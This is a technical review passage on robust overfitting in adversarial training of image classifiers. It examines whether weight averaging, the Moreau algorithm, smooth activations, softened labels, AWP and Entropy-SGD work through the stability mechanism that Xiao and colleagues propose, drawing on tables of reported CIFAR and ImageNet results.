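Weight averaging trains the network as usual but uses an average of the parameters visited during training as the final model. In their 2022 paper, Xiao and colleagues proved that for convex losses the average over a whole run satisfies

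expected robust generalization gap ≤ L(η/2 + L/n) · Σαₜ,

which is half their bound for the last parameters. Their bound on the optimization error stays the same.

The proof amounts to the triangle inequality. The distance between two averages is at most the average distance between the runs. If the bound on that distance grows linearly during training, its average is half its final value, so averaging gives the same bound on the gap as stopping halfway through the run. In this theory, averaging acts like a milder form of early stopping.

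The factor of one half also requires a constant step size. On Rice and colleagues' schedule, most of the bound accumulates early, so most of the averaged models already have a large bound. Averaging over that run lowers the bound to 73% of the final model's, from 259 to about 189 with the constants used earlier. Averaging also reduces the term in ε, but that term still does not shrink as n grows, which is consistent with how the 2024 paper describes weight averaging, as not provably stable.

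In practice, people usually average over a much shorter period by setting u ← τu + (1 − τ)θ after every update, with a decay rate τ just below 1. This exponential average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − τ) updates. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used τ = 0.999 over about 39,000 updates in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*. Averaging over the last thousand updates would lower the bound by less than 3%, even at a constant step size.

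A bound based on the triangle inequality may not capture the main benefit of weight averaging. In the regression example, SGD with a step size of 0.01 keeps crossing the kink at θ = 1, and two runs can be at different points of the cycle at any moment. Their running averages both settle near 1 and differ less than the current parameters do. The bound averages the distances between the runs, so it does not account for this cancellation.

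The exponential average is also the third step of the Moreau algorithm, with s = 1 − τ. If p = 0, the pull disappears, θ follows ordinary adversarial training, and u is its running average. Weight averaging is therefore the limit of the Moreau algorithm as p goes to zero with one update per round. But the stability bound contains 1/p, so it grows without limit as p shrinks, and for a weakly convex loss it fails once p falls to ω. The guarantee therefore requires a strong pull and does not cover plain weight averaging.

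### The experiments

Xiao and colleagues started with a ten-dimensional toy problem using an ℓ1 loss, which is convex and has kinks. For a single coordinate with loss |θ|, the envelope is pu²/2 when |u| is at most 1/p and |u| − 1/(2p) otherwise. SGD at a fixed step size keeps overshooting zero, while the reference point slows down as it approaches zero. The inner problem is small enough to solve accurately, so the example can illustrate the theorem, but it is a poor guide to networks trained with a few inexact steps.

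They then trained networks on CIFAR and SVHN and presented the learning curves as evidence that the method mitigates robust overfitting. The main comparison of final models uses AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with the difference in percentage points in the last column. The extra data are images labeled by a classifier.

| Training method | Extra data | SGD | Moreau algorithm | Gain |
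|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | no | 50.80 | 51.66 | 0.86 |
| TRADES | no | 51.91 | 55.23 | 3.32 |
| Adversarial training | yes | 58.41 | 59.14 | 0.73 |
| TRADES | yes | 59.45 | 62.76 | 3.31 |

The SGD figures come from Gowal and colleagues, who used a validation set to stop training early. The baselines had therefore avoided most of the late decline in robustness, and the table shows the models' peak robustness. The first gain is small but larger than the 0.23-point spread they report for that baseline.

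Xiao and colleagues argue that the algorithm's gain adds to the gains from other improvements. The results with extra data fit this claim closely, since the algorithm adds 0.86 points without the data and 0.73 with it in ordinary adversarial training, and 3.32 and 3.31 under TRADES. The results for TRADES itself do not fit, because the algorithm's gain is about four times as large there as in ordinary adversarial training. The stability theory does not predict this interaction.

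Both figures for the Moreau algorithm with extra data also appear in the 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues. In that paper, 59.14% is the result of ordinary adversarial training with weight averaging at τ = 0.995, and 62.76% is the result for a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES, weight averaging and several other changes. The second figure comes from AutoAttack combined with a further attack, while AutoAttack alone gave 62.80%. Repeated runs vary by about 0.25 points, so two matches to the second decimal are unlikely to be a coincidence. The most likely explanation is that the 2024 table reuses the published results, perhaps because weight averaging is a limiting case of the new algorithm. Whatever the reason, these two rows cannot show an advantage over weight averaging.

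They also can't show that the gains from the algorithm and from extra data are additive. The recipe behind the 62.76% also included the smooth activation function SiLU and a larger share of extra images in each batch. When each change was tested separately in ordinary adversarial training with extra data, SiLU added 1.13 points, the larger share of extra images 0.95 and weight averaging 0.73. Averaging may therefore account for only about a fifth of the 3.31 points in the last row.

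Without extra data, weight averaging does at least as well as the Moreau algorithm in ordinary adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues obtained between 52.1% and 52.3% with decay rates from 0.995 to 0.999, compared with the Moreau algorithm's 51.66% in the table. With TRADES, the Moreau algorithm's 55.23% is higher than the 54.44% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached with weight averaging. But their set-up was different. Their network had the same depth and width, but they used SiLU and larger batches, and they reached 53.66% without averaging, 1.75 points above the TRADES baseline in the table. Differences in set-up can therefore produce about half of the Moreau algorithm's 3.32-point gain without any smoothing.

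### Whether the pull matters

In a more direct test, reported in the appendix to the 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues varied p from 0 to 100,000 and found no trend in robust accuracy. When they varied the rate at which the reference point follows the parameters, robust accuracy ranged from 56.86% to 63.17%.

Performance at p = 0 was about as good as at the other settings, even though the inner problem is no longer strongly convex there and the theorem gives no guarantee. This suggests that the pull did not produce the improvement. Nobody measured ω for these networks, so it is unclear at which values of p the theorem starts to apply. If it applies only at large values, meeting its condition made no visible difference.

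The largest values of p raise a further doubt. The exact inner solution lies within L/p of the reference point, because the pull must balance a gradient of length at most L. With L = 1 and p = 100,000, the reference point can move by at most 0.00001 per round. Even with s = 1, it would travel less than 0.8 in 78,000 rounds, which is most likely too little to train a network from random weights. Plain gradient steps would also need a learning rate below 2/p = 0.00002 to follow the pull, because larger steps overshoot the reference point by more each time. Normal accuracy at this setting suggests that the pull hardly acted as the theory describes. For example, the pull has no effect on an inner run that starts at the reference point and takes a single step, because θ − u is still zero.

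The averaging rate also has a strong effect in plain weight averaging. With extra data, Gowal and colleagues got 59.1% at τ = 0.995 but only 57.2% at τ = 0.999, which is worse than no averaging. The experiments therefore support averaging the parameters but give little support to the theorem. A test of the theorem would fix the averaging rate, solve the inner problem accurately and compare p = 0 with values above ω. It would be best to start with a convex model, where ω is zero and solving the inner problem accurately is computationally feasible.

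### What averaging does in practice

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the benefit of weight averaging as ensembling. If the network's output is close to linear in the parameters over the range being averaged, then averaging the parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging the models' predictions. Averaging predictions helps when the models are about equally good but make different mistakes. They compared three checkpoints from one training run with CutMix, an augmentation that replaces part of each image with a patch from another. The checkpoints had similar robust accuracy, but of the 10,000 test images, each misclassified on average 888 that the other two classified correctly.

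They predicted that weight averaging helps most when robust accuracy holds steady late in training. With CutMix, which prevented the late decline, averaging raised robust accuracy from about 52.5% to 57.5%. With ordinary random cropping, where the decline occurs, it added only 0.8 points. However, the largest gain came without augmentation, from 42.3% to 49.7%, even though overfitting should be worst there. Averaging can evidently recover some of the robust accuracy lost in unregularized training. This result fits a stability account better than it fits their hypothesis.

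Averaging the outputs of models trained on different versions of the dataset does have a general stability guarantee. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber and Samworth, 2026) develops a theory of algorithms that average their output over randomly altered data. Bagging, for example, trains many models on random subsets. If each subset contains half of the n examples and the output lies between 0 and 1, then deleting a randomly chosen example changes the averaged output at a fixed test point by at most about 1/(2√n) in root mean square, or 0.002 for CIFAR-10. This holds for any training algorithm, whether or not the loss is smooth.

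Weight averaging has no such protection, since every checkpoint comes from the same dataset and the differing example can influence all of them. Even bagging may not close the generalization gap. If the algorithm only memorizes its data, bagging with half-size subsets gives an average loss of 1/2 on the training examples and 1 on new ones. The gap can remain because it depends on how each example affects its own loss, while the guarantee covers only a test point chosen in advance.

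Weight averaging also does not stop robust overfitting. In Gowal and colleagues' runs, the averaged model held its higher accuracy for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping time mattered less. But Rebuffi and colleagues found that with random cropping, the averaged model also lost robust accuracy after the learning rate dropped, because the exponential average gives less and less weight to the earlier, better parameters. Under this augmentation, the best decay rate was 0.9925, and longer averages included too many deteriorated models. Wang and colleagues also used weight averaging, but still observed the late decline when they trained without generated images.

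## Smoothing the network, its targets or its weights

Xiao and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to a term in their bounds that is proportional to L_z, the rate at which the parameter gradient changes with the input. If they are right, lowering L_z at a fixed perturbation radius should reduce robust overfitting. Three kinds of remedy might lower L_z: replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function, softening the training labels, and steering training towards flat regions of the loss.

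Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared all three kinds of smoothing in one set-up. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with a seven-step attack at ε = 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The test figures come from AutoAttack on 1,000 images and have a standard error of about 1.6 points each. SiLU, Mish and GELU are smooth activation functions. Label smoothing moves a fixed share of the target probability to the other classes, while label noise changes some labels at random. Entropy-SGD and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), both described below, steer training towards flat regions of the loss.

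| Change to adversarial training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Loss | Last, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 37.2 | 8.2 | 89.3 |
| SiLU | 46.3 | 40.0 | 6.3 | 94.4 |
| Mish | 46.3 | 40.2 | 6.1 | 94.7 |
| GELU | 43.3 | 38.9 | 4.4 | 96.8 |
| Label smoothing | 46.0 | 38.8 | 7.2 | 92.0 |
| Label noise | 44.5 | 43.8 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| Weight averaging | 47.0 | 40.0 | 7.0 | 90.0 |
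| Entropy-SGD | 43.1 | 41.4 | 1.7 | 53.9 |
| AWP | 46.4 | 45.7 | 0.7 | 56.9 |

### Smooth activation functions

A single hidden unit shows how the activation function affects L_z. Let the unit's output be vσ(w·x), with weights v and w and activation σ. Its gradient with respect to w is vσ′(w·x)x, and the derivative of that gradient with respect to the input is

v[σ″(w·x) · xwᵀ + σ′(w·x) · I].

A smooth activation keeps the first term finite, unlike ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, and a gently curved one makes it small. The second term remains, and the weights can grow during training, so a smooth activation does not guarantee a small L_z.

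In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a single-step attack at ε = 4/255 and tested it with 200 PGD steps. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%. In another experiment, they kept ReLU in the network but used the derivative of a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Robust accuracy rose by 1.5 points when only the attack used the smooth derivative, by 2.8 when only the parameter updates did, and by 3.9 when both did.

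The 2.8-point gain is the most relevant to stability, because the proofs concern the parameter updates. But the smooth updates also lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59, so at least part of the gain probably came from better optimization. They slightly improved ordinary training too.

Xie and colleagues also varied the size of the kink, using ELU, an activation with slope 1 for positive inputs and an adjustable slope a just below zero. Robust accuracy was 41.1% at a = 1, where ELU is smooth, and fell steadily to 33.2% as a increased to 2. With CELU, a variant that stays smooth for every a, robust accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. This is good evidence that kinks in the activation function hurt adversarial training on ImageNet, but it does not show that kinks cause the late decline, because Xie and colleagues report only one robust accuracy per run. Robust accuracy fell by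 1.8 points when they doubled the length of training with ReLU. They do not describe the same test with a smooth activation.

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) did compare checkpoints in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with ten attack steps at ε = 8/255 and used held-out images to choose the best checkpoint. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under a 20-step attack. Curvature is the largest value of σ″, and LiSHT is the function x·tanh(x).

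| Activation | Curvature | CIFAR-10: best | CIFAR-10: last | CIFAR-10: last, training | CIFAR-100: best | CIFAR-100: last | CIFAR-100: last, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 50.3 | 47.2 | 92.3 | 22.5 | 18.6 | 93.6 |
| ReLU | kink | 51.1 | 49.3 | 82.5 | 25.9 | 18.8 | 79.9 |
| GELU | 0.8 | 50.2 | 49.3 | 65.5 | 26.3 | 21.6 | 58.0 |
| Mish | 0.6 | 49.6 | 49.2 | 57.0 | 25.9 | 24.3 | 39.7 |
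| SiLU | 0.5 | 49.4 | 48.9 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 24.3 | 37.8 |

On CIFAR-100, SiLU's best checkpoint was about as robust as ReLU's, and its last checkpoint was 5.5 points more robust. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 0.5 points from the best checkpoint to the last with SiLU, compared with 1.8 points with ReLU, but only because SiLU's peak was lower. The final SiLU network was no more robust than the final ReLU network. LiSHT is also smooth, yet it lost more robust accuracy than ReLU did on CIFAR-10.

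Singla and colleagues also varied the curvature directly, using the function x·sigmoid(bx), whose curvature is b/2. As b rose from 0.5 to 10, the gap between robust training and test accuracy grew from 1.8 to 38.6 points, but final robust test accuracy also rose, from 45.2% to 50.6%. At b = 10 the best checkpoint reached about 51.4%, 0.33 points above ReLU's, so the late decline from best to final checkpoint was only about 0.8 points. This was no more than GELU's decline, although the curvature was six times as high. In these runs, curvature predicted the generalization gap well but the late decline poorly.

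A small gap did not require removing the kink either. LeakyReLU has slope k for negative inputs, so its slope jumps by 1 − k at zero. With k = 0.5 the gap was 4.0 points, compared with 33.0 for ReLU. L_z, the constant in the theorem, is infinite for both functions, so it cannot explain the difference. A stability account could still explain it by the size of the jumps.

The results for SiLU on CIFAR-10 also conflict. In Stutz and colleagues' runs, the SiLU network fitted 94% of the attacked training images and lost 6.3 points of robust accuracy after its peak, whereas in Singla and colleagues' runs it fitted 56% and lost 0.5 points. The two groups used different learning rates, schedules and numbers of attack steps, and it is unclear which of these matters. Xie and colleagues found that SiLU hurt robustness on CIFAR-10 and raised training error by 4.1 points, which suggests that it can make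 the training set harder to fit.

To explain their results, Singla and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the second derivative with respect to the input, which was smaller for activations with low curvature. This is a different quantity from L_z, and reducing it could even make the robust loss less smooth. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, proved a local version of the smoothness result for strongly concave inner problems. If the worst input lies inside the perturbation ball and the loss curves downward there at a rate of at least c in every direction, the robust loss is locally smooth with constant

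β + L_z²/c.

Flattening the loss around the image lowers c, which lets the worst input move further. An activation function that halves both L_z and c still halves the second term, but one that halves only c doubles it.

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) tests smoothing after training in very wide networks, where robust risk rises during long training. The method evaluates the trained predictor at randomly shifted copies of each test input, discards extreme outputs and averages the rest. This kept the risk stable for up to a million steps on one-dimensional data, but it performed poorly on high-dimensional synthetic data and real data. Because the method does not change training, good results would not have shown that training had become more stable.

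### Softened targets

*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined distillation with weight averaging. According to AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, the loss adds two penalties to the ordinary robust loss, one for departing from the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher and one for departing from those of a normally trained teacher. The teachers' predictions spread probability over several classes, which discourages the student from becoming fully confident.

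For two classes, let f be the network's score for one of them, p the probability it assigns to that class and q the target probability. The parameter gradient of the cross-entropy loss is (p − q)∇_θ f. With q fixed, its derivative with respect to the input is

(p − q) · ∂²f/∂x∂θ + p(1 − p) · ∇ₓf ∇_θfᵀ.

A softer target shrinks the first term on images that the network cannot fit. But it can increase the second term on images that the network has fitted, because it lowers p on those images, and p(1 − p) rises from about 0.01 at p = 0.99 to 0.09 at p = 0.9. Label smoothing therefore does not necessarily lower L_z. Distillation is more likely than label smoothing to lower it if the teacher also receives the attacked image, because the target then changes with the input. If the attack changes the teacher's and student's outputs in the same way, the changes in p and q cancel.

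The published command for Chen and colleagues' method turns on both distillation and weight averaging, so separating their effects requires other experiments. In Stutz and colleagues' runs, weight averaging alone raised the peak by 1.6 points but still left a decline of 7.0 points. In the memorization study by Dong, Xu and colleagues, averaging past predictions instead of weights nearly removed the decline. Softened targets can therefore remove most of the decline without weight averaging, which mainly raises the peak, although the comparison is indirect because the set-ups differ. Wei and colleagues cite an improvement from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 for distillation but don't specify the checkpoint. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2024) combines the two techniques again by using a weight-averaged copy of the network to supply the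 soft labels.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a newer paper, shows that soft labels are not enough. Distilling from a network's most robust checkpoint reduced robust overfitting in a student of the same kind, while distilling from its last checkpoint made it worse. This experiment avoids a problem with the earlier comparison of a confident and an uncertain teacher, which involved different architectures. The effect seems to depend on which images get uncertain predictions from the teacher. In the study's two-class theory, a good teacher gives an unlearnable image a probability of one half. If the student also predicts one half, p − q = 0, so the image produces no gradient that would push the student to memorize it. Lowering L_z would only make the gradient less sensitive to the attack.

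The contrast between label smoothing and label noise also counts against smoothing as the only explanation. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so with matching settings both methods give the same average gradient on a given attacked image. Yet robust accuracy fell by 7.2 points after its peak with label smoothing and by only 0.7 with label noise. Stutz and colleagues suggest that label noise may help because of its extra randomness.

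Other explanations of why soft labels work don't involve stability. Dong, Liu and Shang argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that the original labels do not suit the attacked images, much as the memorization study does, so a softer target may be more accurate. Wei and colleagues found that a distilled network, unlike an ordinary adversarially trained one, relied on features shared between classes about as much at its last checkpoint as at its best.

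### Flatness in weight space

Wu, Xia and Wang proposed AWP in 2020. It perturbs the weights as well as the images, solving

minimize over θ: max { R_S(θ + ν) : ‖νₗ‖ ≤ ξ‖θₗ‖ for every layer l }.

At each step, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the images, moves the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This penalizes solutions in sharp valleys, where a small change in the weights raises the loss. In Stutz and colleagues' runs, AWP reduced the late decline from 8.2 points to 0.7, but robust overfitting returned when the weight perturbation size, ξ, was too small.

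AWP's success is hard to reconcile with the view that kinks cause the decline, because its second maximization adds kinks. In the one-parameter regression example, perturbing the weight by a relative amount ξ has the same effect on the prediction as perturbing the input x = 1 by ξ. With ε = 0.1, the slope of the robust loss jumps by 0.40 near a perfect fit. Adding AWP with ξ = 0.01 raises the jump to 0.44. In a deep network, AWP might still lead training to a region where the jumps are smaller, but its objective does not require this.

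Kanai and colleagues chose Entropy-SGD specifically to deal with nonsmoothness. It replaces the training loss with

−log ∫ exp( −R_S(θ′) − (p/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² ) dθ′,

where p is now the strength of a pull towards θ, as in the Moreau envelope. The envelope uses the single best point near θ, while Entropy-SGD averages over many nearby points, giving more weight to those with low loss. The gradient is p(θ − θ̄), where θ̄ is the weighted mean of the nearby points, and the algorithm estimates θ̄ with a short run of noisy gradient steps.

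Kanai and colleagues proved that this gradient is Lipschitz on bounded sets even when the robust loss has kinks. If the robust loss is convex, the new loss is p-smooth, like the Moreau envelope. Replacing one training example then moves θ̄ by at most 2L/(np), so exact Entropy-SGD would have the same stability bound as the exact Moreau algorithm, with no term in ε. In practice they estimated θ̄ with 20 or 30 steps, and the bound does not cover this estimate.

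Their experiments used three runs per setting. They stopped training early based on test accuracy, so the table shows peak robust accuracy, in percent. The CIFAR-10 figures are for AutoAttack and the others are for PGD.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | Entropy-SGD | AWP | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 49.9 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 51.9 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 54.7 |
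| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 27.7 | 28.7 | 31.0 | 30.9 |

In one study, Entropy-SGD raised peak robust accuracy in every comparison with ordinary adversarial training. In Stutz and colleagues' runs, it lowered the peak by 2.3 points but greatly reduced the decline that followed. Entropy-SGD therefore helped the final or the selected model in both studies, but in different ways.

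### Smoother gradients or less fitting

None of these studies reports L_z, the size of the gradient jumps or the distance between neighbouring runs before and after a remedy, so their results don't show why a remedy works. The closest measurements are Stutz and colleagues' measures of flatness, or how much the robust loss rises when the weights change and the attack is recomputed. Across their models, average flatness and robust test loss correlated at 0.85. During ordinary adversarial training, the loss became sharper as robust overfitting set in.

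Flatness measures reflect both kinks and ordinary curvature. In the regression example, moving θ from 1 by a distance r in either direction raises the robust loss by 0.2r + 1.01r² on average. The first term, which comes from the kink, makes up 95% of the increase at r = 0.01 but only 28% at r = 0.5, which is half of θ's starting value. Stutz and colleagues' average measure likewise let the weights in each layer change by up to half their norm. Repeating the measurement on individual images at several much smaller distances could separate the two effects, since a kink raises the loss in proportion to r and curvature raises it in proportion to r².

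Flatness alone doesn't explain the results for smooth activations either. The SiLU network was sharper than the ReLU baseline by the average measure (1.71 against 1.21), but its robust accuracy fell less.

How closely a network fits its attacked training images predicts the decline about as well as any measure of smoothness. Stutz and colleagues tested 19 training variants, including some without smoothing, such as stronger data augmentation. Variants with final robust training accuracy of 70% or less lost at most 3.3 points after their peak, while those above 88% lost between 4.4 and 8.2. Stutz and colleagues attribute the success of many remedies to regularization that prevents the network from fully fitting the training set, as the memorization accounts would also predict. Singla and colleagues' high-curvature network is an exception because it fitted 89% of its attacked training images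 yet lost less than a point.

A fair test would compare remedies at equal robust training accuracy. It would also estimate L_z at each checkpoint as the largest singular value of the mixed second derivative of the loss on attacked images. If smoothing works as Xiao and colleagues' theory suggests, the smoother network should lose less robust test accuracy even when both networks fit the training images equally well.
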